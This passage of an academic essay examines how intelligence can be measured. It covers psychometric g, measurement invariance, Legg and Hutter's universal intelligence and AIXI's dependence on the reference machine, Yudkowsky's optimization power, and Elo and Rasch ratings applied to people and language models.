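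Borsboom and Dolan treat *g* as a variable on which each person has a position. They distinguish it from a mechanism such as the heart, which each person has whether or not hearts differ. They were replying to Satoshi Kanazawa, who had proposed that *g* evolved as a mental module for dealing with new problems, such as a fire spreading towards the camp. Even if humans have such a module, they argue, it isn't *g*, because evidence about how people differ is not evidence of a module that everyone shares.

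*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) concludes that *g*, as a latent variable (a quantity inferred from observed scores), can explain why one person scored higher than another, but that the standard model doesn't describe what produced either person's answers. In the paper's example, Einstein is asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence as a further step.

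The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has complained that many people who write about AI misunderstand *g*. In his view, psychologists use "intelligence" both for abilities that all humans share and for differences between humans, and *g* belongs to the second use. He calls it a serious misunderstanding to think that research on *g* has discovered a distinct mental faculty called general intelligence, which engineers might build. He also mocks the idea of a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900. Such a score would be 53 standard deviations above the average of a human norming sample, and no sample could make that number meaningful.

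Miller is right about the statistic. But "artificial general intelligence" usually refers to a system that can do many different things, and people can want to build one without having any view about *g*. The mistake is to cite the positive manifold as evidence that breadth comes from a single faculty. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure how general one agent's abilities are without comparing people, but their measure isn't *g*.

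### From many people to one

The psychologist Peter Molenaar has spent much of his career arguing that we can't infer from *g* even how abilities are organised inside a typical person.

A correlation across people can have the opposite sign from the relation within each of them. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing as an example. People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate, but any one of them will make more errors if forced to speed up.

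Molenaar and his colleagues showed that factors can mislead in a similar way. They simulated people whose scores varied over time, giving each person a different structure with between one and four factors. A single factor was enough to account for the differences between these people. In another simulation, Molenaar found that people's factor scores from the analysis across people correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with those from their own scores over time. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues explain that the analysis across people depends partly on differences in their average scores, and these averages needn't follow the pattern of any one person's changes over time.

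The two kinds of analysis agree fully only if a process is ergodic, which means that each person's scores have stable statistical properties over time and the same laws govern everyone. Molenaar and Campbell argue in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions. IQ clearly doesn't. If it did, and 20 per cent of people scored above 115, each person would score above 115 on 20 per cent of occasions.

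Simulations can show only what is possible. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) studied real people in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They used data from 101 young adults who did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. Working memory accounted for the largest share of the common variance both within people and between them, but the general factor was much less prominent within people.

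This is strong evidence that *g* doesn't describe how a person's performance changes from day to day. It is weaker evidence against a common cause. If *g* were brain size, for example, which doesn't change from one day to the next, it would affect all of a person's scores every day without making them rise and fall together. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues likewise point out that, for any stable trait, no factor can be extracted from one person's results if they vary over time only because of error.

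### How much a pattern across people can show

The obvious reply to the clone argument is that it applies equally to height. Height doesn't vary in a population of clones, so it correlates with nothing, yet every clone has a height. So although a statistic disappears when differences do, whatever caused the differences may still exist within individuals.

Patterns across people can also be good evidence about what happens inside them. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer, which develops inside individuals, largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Borsboom and his co-authors had already granted in 2003 that differences between people must come from processes in individuals, because they have no other possible source. Naftali Weinberger went further, arguing that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within each person. In his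 reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden think that comparing *g* to height isn't yet justified. We can measure one person's height without reference to anyone else, and we know how to change it. A shorter person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person in ordinary ones, so a difference between two people has the same effect as a change in one. Nobody has done the equivalent for *g*. The most convincing demonstration that *g* is like height would be an intervention on one brain process that raised a person's scores on many kinds of tests, roughly in proportion to the tests' loadings on *g*.

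Defenders of *g* more often point out that it predicts how people do at school and work, and that it is partly heritable. Both facts are well established and rule out *g* being a mere artefact of how psychologists add up scores, but neither requires a single cause. In the mutualism model, the sum of a person's limits would predict anything that depends on many abilities, and if genes influence each limit separately, the sum will also be heritable. Jensen also argued that the tests with the highest loadings on *g* tend to be the most heritable. This looks like better evidence for one biological cause, but van der Maas and colleagues say their model can account for it too.

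The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that *g* corresponds to nothing in people. People with high scores differ from people with low scores in features of their brains, which would still be there if everyone else vanished. But they may not all differ in the same way. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden expect that two equally intelligent people will often fail the same question for different reasons, one because he can't remember the pattern and the other because he can't rotate it in his mind. Times Higher Education's *'g' is for ability but it's also for genes* insists that an account of cognitive abilities without *g* "loses the plot entirely", but even it says that *g* is about individual differences and not average performance.

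### When equal scores mean equal ability

If *g* is a position among other people, comparing people from different groups takes more than giving them the same test. The test also has to work in the same way in both groups, which is what measurement invariance means. For this purpose it helps to leave the scores in points instead of standardising them, so that the one-factor model becomes:

score = intercept + (loading × ability) + a part specific to the test

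The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and the loading is now the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds.

Researchers check for invariance in steps, each stricter than the last. They start by asking whether the structure is the same, with the same tests depending on the same abilities in both groups. An arithmetic test written in long sentences might measure arithmetic in native speakers but mostly reading in recent immigrants. If the structure matches, they check whether the loadings are equal, so that an extra unit of ability is worth the same number of points in each group. Then they check the intercepts. If these are equal too, people with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. (A still stricter version also requires the specific parts to vary equally.)

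Suppose groups A and B have the same average ability, which we set at zero. The structure and loadings are also the same, but the vocabulary test uses words that are more common where group A lives. This lowers everyone's score in group B by 6 points.

| | Points per unit of ability | Average in A | Average in B | Actual gap | Gap if B were one unit less able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 6 | 25 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
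| Arithmetic | 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Shape puzzles | 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 15 |

Group B has a lower total despite having equal ability. A psychologist couldn't detect this from the correlations within each group, because taking 6 points from everyone in a group doesn't change how the group's scores correlate. Analysing each group separately would give the same *g* with the same loadings in both.

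The problem does show up in the averages. A real difference in the common ability would produce gaps in proportion to the loadings, as in the last column. The actual gaps are 6, 0 and 0, so the intercepts can't all be equal. But if unfamiliar wording had happened to lower group B's scores by 6, 5 and 4 points on the three tests, we couldn't distinguish that from a real difference in ability using the scores alone.

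### The rise in scores over generations

The large rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, often called the Flynn effect, is a real case of this problem. Later generations got more questions right on the same tests. If the tests were invariant, the higher scores would mean that the underlying abilities had risen.

Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked this in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (2004). They reanalysed five sets of scores from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each comparing groups that had taken the same battery about ten to sixty years apart. Invariance failed, as the subtest gains didn't fit the pattern that a rise in the common factors would have produced, and the intercepts had shifted. This means that people in the earlier and later groups with the same underlying ability would be expected to score differently, on average, on some subtests.

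The gains are still real. People did get better at answering the questions, and some of the particular skills involved may be valuable. But a gain of, say, 10 IQ points between two generations can't be read as a 10-point rise in *g*. *g* may still have risen, since a rise in the common factors could have been part of the change.

The failure is compatible with a good general factor in each generation. Flynn took this view. Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition* (2007) quotes him saying "there is nothing really the matter with the concept of *g*", provided one is interested in how individuals differ and not in development within individuals or across generations. The essay argues that he concedes too much, because there is plenty wrong with *g* even for adults tested at a single time. But Flynn was right on the narrower point. Whatever makes some Dutch adults score higher than others in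 the same year need not be what raised Dutch scores between the 1960s and the 1990s.

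## Scoring an agent by the goals it achieves

An IQ score needs a norming sample, and nobody has a sensible one for machines. One machine can outperform another by many orders of magnitude, as Legg and Hutter pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and the typical machine keeps improving, so a machine's rank among other machines would soon mean little. They wanted a score that didn't depend on how other agents perform. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, proposed a different measure in 2008. Both are meant to measure how competently an agent pursues its goals. Neither uses correlations between people, so both could give a score to someone in a population of clones.

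### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If it guesses correctly, it keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

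We can explain a goal to a person in words, but not to a cat or most machines, so Legg and Hutter use reward to convey the goal, as animal trainers use treats. In a narrow sense, every agent has the same goal, to collect reward, but what earns reward depends on the environment. It might be winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another.

An agent's universal intelligence is then:

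sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × (the agent's expected total reward in that environment)

"All environments" means every environment that a computer program could simulate. These can include chance events, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

The expected total reward is the average total over those chance events. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when the rewards are added up. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 on every turn. The totals are 90 and 36 after 100 turns, but 900 and 936 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much one values later rewards, and Legg and Hutter didn't want to decide that in advance. They therefore allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that each environment has its own balance between early and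 late rewards.

*K*, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours agents who would say 10, even though those agents will sometimes be wrong. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each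 one, handing over the note whenever the answer is yes. After a few rounds, any intelligent player will keep saying yes. If the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, a player who hasn't spotted the pattern may survive by luck. But the version without the shooting has a shorter program, so it gets more weight.

The calculation is easy to follow with only three environments and two agents, A and B:

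| *K* | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.4/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.278, and B's is slightly higher at 0.6/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.291. B earns nine times as much as A in the most complex environment, but this raises B's score by only 0.025 relative to A's.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, and Legg and Hutter can rank only simple agents with any confidence. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even the most obvious patterns. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment among all those in the sum. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations would score higher.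 Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, given how much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. It is a little odd for a measure of intelligence to leave that open, but the measure does have the advantage that nobody chose its environments to suit humans.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so *K* depends on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose the first environment in the table has a shorter program on a different machine, so that its *K* is 1 instead of 2. The environment's weight rises to 1/2, A's score becomes 0.503 and B's becomes 0.441. A is now more intelligent than B, although neither agent has changed.

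Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes *K* by at most a constant. They expected the choice between two simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

This constant can have a large effect on scores because *K* is an exponent. If *K* can shift by up to *c* bits in either direction, each weight can grow or shrink by a factor of up to 2^*c*. An agent's lead is guaranteed to survive such shifts only if its score is more than 4^*c* times its rival's. For a translation program of only 10 bits, that factor is about a million.

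*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. It examined AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence.

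Once we know AIXI's first move, we can easily rig the measure against AIXI by choosing a reference machine that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on one environment. This environment gives zero reward forever to any agent that starts with that move and full reward to any agent that doesn't. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first move scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also rigged the agent. They picked an arbitrary habit of behaviour and built an AIXI whose reference machine gives a lot of weight to one special environment. This environment looks normal to an agent that keeps to the habit, but gives zero reward forever to an agent that departs from it. While this AIXI keeps to the habit, nothing it observes counts against the special environment, so it goes on expecting to lose all reward if it strays. It departs from the habit only if it expects almost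 no reward from keeping to it. If the habit is to predict every third digit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin. By choosing a bad enough habit, Leike and Hutter could bring AIXI's score on the original measure as close as they liked to the minimum. They also proved that any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, gets almost the maximum score under some reference machine.

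Prediction alone doesn't have this problem. Someone who only predicts a sequence sees each correct answer whether or not they guessed it, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it can't find out that it was wrong to avoid an action it never tries.

Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective", which is true in the sense that the definition doesn't specify a reference machine and the choice of machine can determine how agents rank. But they call the machines they constructed to show this unnatural, and they did not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change the ranking of two real AI systems. Nobody has managed to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do so based on how easily machines simulate one another, but his calculation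 had no stable solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine would exclude many bad choices, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

One might hope to avoid weights by calling one agent better only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens. For any two agents that behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, there is an environment that leads both to the point where they differ, and then pays one of them forever and the other nothing. (A later approach lets environments vote between two agents, but it still has to decide how to count the votes.)

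### Uncomputability and free lunches

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Confirming the value of *K* requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments.

Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity that could be used to compress it. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice they check for a large number of them. If they had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter likewise prefer to define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for better approximations.

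A tester could approximate the measure by generating programs at random, running the agent in the environments they produce, and weighting the results by program length. The tester would also need a substitute for *K*, such as Leonid Levin's measure, which takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in his C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while harder sequences have complexities of 12 or 14. Legg and Hutter describe the results with humans as "intuitively reasonable", though the C-Test measures only whether people can spot patterns, not whether they can act on them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) attempted the harder task of approximating the full measure, and acknowledged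 that turning it into a practical test was not straightforward.

The reply is a good one, since a quantity can be well defined even if no one can compute it. But the approximations require further choices, including a time limit and a sample of environments, and they still depend on the choice of reference machine. That choice may matter even more for them, because short programs dominate the score and a difference of a few bits is large for a short program.

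Another objection is that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and a colleague published in the 1990s. Roughly, these show that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Suppose an agent has seen three zeros and has to predict the next digit. For every world in which the fourth digit is 0, there is an equally weighted world in which it is 1. Predicting 0 is therefore right as often as predicting 1, so learning from experience doesn't help.

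Legg and Hutter answer that they give simpler environments more weight. A program that prints only zeros is shorter than one that prints three zeros and then a one, so on any normal machine predicting 0 earns more. This defeats the objection but makes the measure depend on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if that criticism is right, all agents would tie under equal weights, so somebody still has to decide which environments matter more.

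### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, scores an agent by its own preferences rather than by a reward signal. He ranks all the possible outcomes by those preferences, counts how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divides by the total number of outcomes. A smaller share means the agent hit a smaller target.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, and 4/1,024 is 1/256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the agent's optimization power is 8 bits. The best outcome would have scored 10 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent gets.

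Yudkowsky uses bits because the shares are often very small, and the logarithm turns them into manageable numbers. For example, someone who rearranged the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

He also interprets the score as a measure of surprise. The more bits an outcome has, the less likely it was to happen if nothing was steering toward it, so a high score is evidence that something was. A commenter on the post objected that this resembles a common mistake in statistics. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome worth 10 bits. The chance of doing that well by luck was only 1 in 1,024, but the outcome is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better. The commenter is right, so to use the score as evidence, we also need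 to know what an optimizer would probably have achieved.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of an agent's ability. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 14 million scores nearly 24 bits by luck. Even an agent that picks one of the 1,024 outcomes at random will average about 1.4 bits, because every outcome except the worst scores above zero. To score the agent, we have to average over many occasions and decide which ones to include. Legg and Hutter's measure requires the same decision about environments.

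### What counts as one outcome

The number of bits depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In the example, 1,020 of the outcomes were worse than the one the agent achieved. If someone treats many of these as the same and groups them into 12 kinds of failure, the agent has landed among the best 4 of 16 outcomes. It now has 2 bits of optimization power, though it did the same thing.

A 2018 post, *A universal score for optimizers*, proposes a closely related measure called the C-score, which counts the agent's possible actions instead of the possible outcomes. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a bot acting at random does at least as well as the agent, so the better the agent does, the higher its score. The post was meant to allow comparisons such as "AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess". But a commenter noticed that merging several similar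 actions into one also changes the C-score.

The post itself describes how an agent can appear increasingly good at optimizing just by repeating the same mediocre choice. In its example, an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that many points. If it picks 8, three of the ten options are at least as good, so it scores 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, it gets 16 points. Only 15 of the 100 possible pairs of numbers do at least as well, so it scores 2.7 bits. After ten rounds of picking 8, its score is about 8.5 bits.

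One suggested solution is to compare the agent with random programs instead of random actions. A short program can pick 9 every time, and it will beat our agent however long the game goes on. If that program is 12 bits long, a random program has at least a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing at least as well as our agent, so our agent can never score more than 12 bits. But the length of the program depends on the reference machine, which brings back the problem that Leike and Hutter found.

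Both measures also use only the order of an agent's preferences. If one agent takes the 0.9 from options worth 0, 0.9 and 1 to it, and another takes the 0.1 from options worth 0, 0.1 and 1, each has taken the second best of three and scores 0.6 bits. Most people would say that the first did better. The C-score's author wasn't convinced by this objection, because the sizes of the numbers don't affect which option is best in a game without chance. They do in a game with chance. An agent choosing between a certain second-best outcome and an even gamble on the best or the worst needs to know how much each outcome is worth to it, and so does anyone judging its choice.

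Attempts to include the sizes have not succeeded. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a measure that would use them without being too sensitive to oddities such as how bad the worst outcome is, but did not find one. A few months later, in *Optimisation Measures*, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) listed several properties such a measure should have and showed that no measure could have them all. They took this as evidence against the hope of a mathematical theory of optimization to match Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon's theory starts from probabilities, whereas a theory of optimization would need preferences as well.

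### What would have happened anyway

Counting outcomes treats them as equally likely, but they usually aren't. The boulder, for instance, was going to the valley floor anyway. If one of the 4 best outcomes in the example would have happened half the time without the agent, the agent scores 1 bit, not 8. Yudkowsky accounts for this by allowing outcomes to be weighted by how probable each would be without any optimization.

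But it isn't always clear what "without any optimization" means. If we remove a chess player, there is no game at all, rather than a game with random moves. In a 2012 discussion, *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, one participant suggested measuring how well natural selection has optimized a genome by comparing it with a random sequence of DNA letters. We could also compare the whole animal with a random clump of matter. Evolution would score much higher on the second comparison, because the first starts from something that is already DNA. Another participant objected that someone first has to specify everything the process could have produced, which is hard to do for processes like evolution or a forest fire.

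People often use themselves as the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky notes that humans give almost no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said there had been no progress in AI. They were comparing machines with what any person could do without effort, and the machines still fell below that baseline. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, makes the choice of baseline explicit. He allows intelligence to be expressed either in units of information or relative to the difficulty of the goal, and defines difficulty relative to the ability of the system itself or of some benchmark. A system's score on the second measure therefore depends on which ability is used as the standard.

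### Dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson raised another objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who wants a house on a particular hill will probably get it, but few people would attribute that to great intelligence.

In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from raw optimization power. He proposed measuring intelligence by dividing an agent's optimization power by the resources it used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making it. In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Muehlhauser adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but accepted that it was imprecise.

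Dividing bits by the number of tries can make the same method look less intelligent when it has more time. An agent that tries options at random and keeps the best one will average about 10.8 bits with 1,000 tries and about 20.8 with a million, so its bits per try fall by a factor of about 500. It would be fairer to compare an agent with a random searcher that has the same number of tries, but that is another choice of baseline.

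Resources are also hard to identify. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argued that something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else the agent wants, so whether time or money counts depends on the agent's ultimate goal. The reader concluded that dividing by resources makes sense for intermediate goals but not for an agent's whole set of ultimate goals, because the agent has nothing else to save the resources for. Earlier optimization is also hard to count. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the machine searched for good moves in every game, so the resources used for a single win depend on how many games we spread the programming over.

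Legg and Hutter leave the resources an agent uses out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If such a machine could succeed in a wide range of environments, they would count it as intelligent, however inefficient it was. They do want to know how efficient machines are, but they treat that as a separate question.

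Measuring competence separately from the resources used seems the better approach. A single ratio can't distinguish an agent that achieves a great deal with many resources from one that achieves little with few, and that difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent or fear it. François Chollet's measure also treats efficiency as central, but it counts the experience a system needs to learn a skill. Separating competence from resources doesn't fully answer Hanson, though, since a billionaire's money is part of the situation rather than the person. To compare people's abilities, we would have to give them the same starting position.

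### Whose goals?

A score for achieving goals needs to specify the goals. In universal intelligence, the goals come from the environments, so agents that pursue other goals score badly however capable they are. Leike and Hutter give the extreme example of AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. It needs exactly the same abilities as AIXI, because seeking low rewards is just as hard as seeking high ones. Yet it has the lowest score of any agent, well below one that acts at random.

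The AI researcher Jessica Taylor objects to universal intelligence for this reason. She argues that a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible shouldn't be called stupid for making few staples.

Optimization power avoids that mistake by using the agent's own preferences, but we then have to work out what those preferences are. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce some pattern. If a mind wanted exactly that pattern, it achieved 30 bits of optimization, because only one of about a billion possible patterns would satisfy it. We could say the same about any other pattern. If we can choose the preferences after seeing the outcome, everything, even a boulder, gets a perfect score.

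Yudkowsky's solution is to attribute goals only when doing so helps with prediction. He puts this in terms of message length. Describing the pattern takes about 30 bits, and so does specifying a mind that wanted it, so mentioning the mind saves nothing. But if the same pattern comes up ten times in a row, specifying it once instead of ten times saves nearly 270 bits. Even then, we may not need to mention a mind, because it is simpler to say that a coin always lands heads than that it wants to. Talk of goals is useful when we can't predict each step but can predict the outcome. If a farmer blocks a hole in the fence, we may not know which way the fox will go next, but we can be fairly sure that it will try to reach the hens.

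This rules out implausible goals but often leaves several reasonable ones. A father who loses a chess game to his young daughter has done badly if he wanted to win and very well if he wanted her to win without noticing that he let her. Watching him play other adults would probably show which he wanted. For many agents, we have no second situation to observe, or their goals change before it arises, as EVR's may have.

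Goals are hardest to infer for mediocre agents, the ones we would most like to score accurately. A very competent agent reveals its goals by achieving them repeatedly. But a mediocre agent's behaviour can be read as a clumsy attempt at one goal or a skilful attempt at another, and we have to infer both the goal and the skill from it. Preferring the simplest combination is sensible, but it again relies on Occam's razor, and an agent's real goals may be complicated.

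Taylor's way around this relies on intermediate goals that are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples will both try to obtain energy, and will behave in much the same way until they start manufacturing. She proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these widely useful goals. "Tends to" allows for bad luck, as averaging over environments does in Legg and Hutter's measure. We could then measure an agent's intelligence before knowing its final goals, and look for those goals afterwards in the remaining differences between equally intelligent agents. This would be particularly helpful for an agent like a mouse, whose brain may not contain anything that corresponds neatly to a final goal.

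Taylor herself points out some of the proposal's problems. Very impatient agents will score badly because they don't stop to gather resources, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible will score even worse, even if it is extremely good at getting what it wants. So the score still depends partly on goals. A commenter argued that gathering resources makes sense only in games with many turns, while an agent can also show intelligence in a single turn, so the proposal describes something intelligent agents often do rather than what intelligence is. Taylor replied that games with many turns matter more, since inventing a new technology takes many steps, though she accepted that answering a mathematics question could be a single turn. Her reply is a good reason to be interested in what the measure tracks, but the measure still fails as a definition, because a mathematician who wants only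 to prove a theorem, and proves it with pencil and paper, has shown great intelligence while acquiring almost no energy or money.

These goals may also not be so widely useful. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions the arguments that power helps with almost any goal. The paper is about whether AI systems would try to disempower humanity, but Taylor's measure depends on a similar assumption. If different goals need different resources, someone will have to decide how to weigh energy against information, and agents whose goals need the favoured resource will look more intelligent. Another commenter thought that agents' resources and means overlap much only when the agents are already very capable. If so, the measure would work better for very powerful systems than for bacteria and mice.

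A score is still meaningful despite these problems. Once we have chosen the environments, their weights, a baseline and the goals, an agent's score is a fact about how it would behave, and it would be the same if every other agent disappeared. So the score can belong to a single agent, unlike an IQ. But reasonable people can make those choices differently, and as in the example of A and B, a change of one bit can reverse a ranking. The environments can also contain other agents, and if two optimizers with opposed goals share an environment, how much each achieves depends on how good the other is.

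## Rating agents by contests between them

When two agents have opposite goals, the same outcome can be very good for one and very bad for the other. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible outcomes, suppose agents A and B rank them in opposite orders. If A gets its fourth best outcome, it scores 8 bits of optimization power. That outcome is 1,021st on B's list, so B scores log₂(1,024/1,021), or about 0.004 bits.

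B may still be very capable. Against a weaker opponent, it might have got its own fourth best outcome and left the opponent with 0.004 bits. Since each score depends so much on the other agent, one option is to stop scoring agents separately and measure only the difference between them, as chess players have done for decades. This fits the view that intelligence is a differential between wills.

### Elo ratings

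Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the rating system that bears his name. Its formula predicts a player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

If A's rating is 200 points higher than B's, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or 76 per cent. If it is 400 points higher, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent. Every further 400 points multiplies A's odds by ten.

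After each game, both ratings move in proportion to how surprising the result was. If the maximum change is 20 points, a player with a 200-point advantage gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Ratings calculated this way depend partly on the order of the games. When researchers have all the results at once, they often use the Bradley–Terry model instead. It predicts results with the same formula but finds the ratings that best fit all the results, so the order makes no difference, as *Inclusion Arena* (2025) points out.

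The formula uses only the gap between two ratings. Players rated 1,600 and 1,400 have the same expected scores as players rated 3,600 and 3,400, so adding a constant to everyone's rating changes no prediction. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play chess against one another, with 40 games for each pair. The choice of zero was arbitrary. They gave the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, a rating of 0, which put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at the top with 1,325. If they had given the second weakest model 0 instead, the same games would have given Gemini a rating of 1,203. They also matched the models against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, at several skill levels to estimate ratings on an established scale, but that scale is also defined by the players on it.

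Elo points have one advantage over IQ points. A 200-point Elo gap means the same expected score at any level, whereas a 15-point IQ gap reflects only two people's positions in a norming sample.

### A test question as an opponent

In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test answers with the same structure:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

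Apart from the units, this is Elo's formula with a question in place of the second player. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73 per cent chance. (One unit is worth about 174 Elo points.)

A test question is therefore like an opponent that doesn't adapt. A chess player who notices that her opponent plays endgames badly can trade pieces to reach an endgame, but a question about fractions stays the same no matter who answers it.

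Rasch's scale also measures only differences, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. But the model lets us compare people who have never competed. Suppose Ann's ability is 1 and Bob's is 0. On a question of difficulty 0, Ann has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly and Bob has a 50 per cent chance. On a question of difficulty 2, their chances are 27 and 12 per cent. In both cases, Ann's odds of answering correctly are 2.7 times Bob's. If the model is right, the gap between their abilities doesn't depend on which questions we use.

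So even if every observation of intelligence is of a difference, there is still something to find out about Ann, because something about her makes the same contribution whichever question she faces.

### When one number per agent is enough

Elo ratings can describe contests accurately only if the gaps between players add up, as voltages do in an ordinary battery circuit. If point A is 2 volts above B and B is 3 volts above C, then A is 5 volts above C. Because the differences add up, engineers can give each point its own number, even though a voltage is a difference between two points.

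This is a stricter condition than transitivity, which requires only that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, showed that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when a game is transitive. Their example has three players. Say that A wins 55 per cent of games against both B and C, while B wins 95 per cent against C. If every pair plays equally often, B wins more games overall than A because it beats C so often, and B's best-fitting rating is about 77 points higher than A's. The formula then predicts that B will win 61 per cent of its games against A, when B actually wins 45 per cent.

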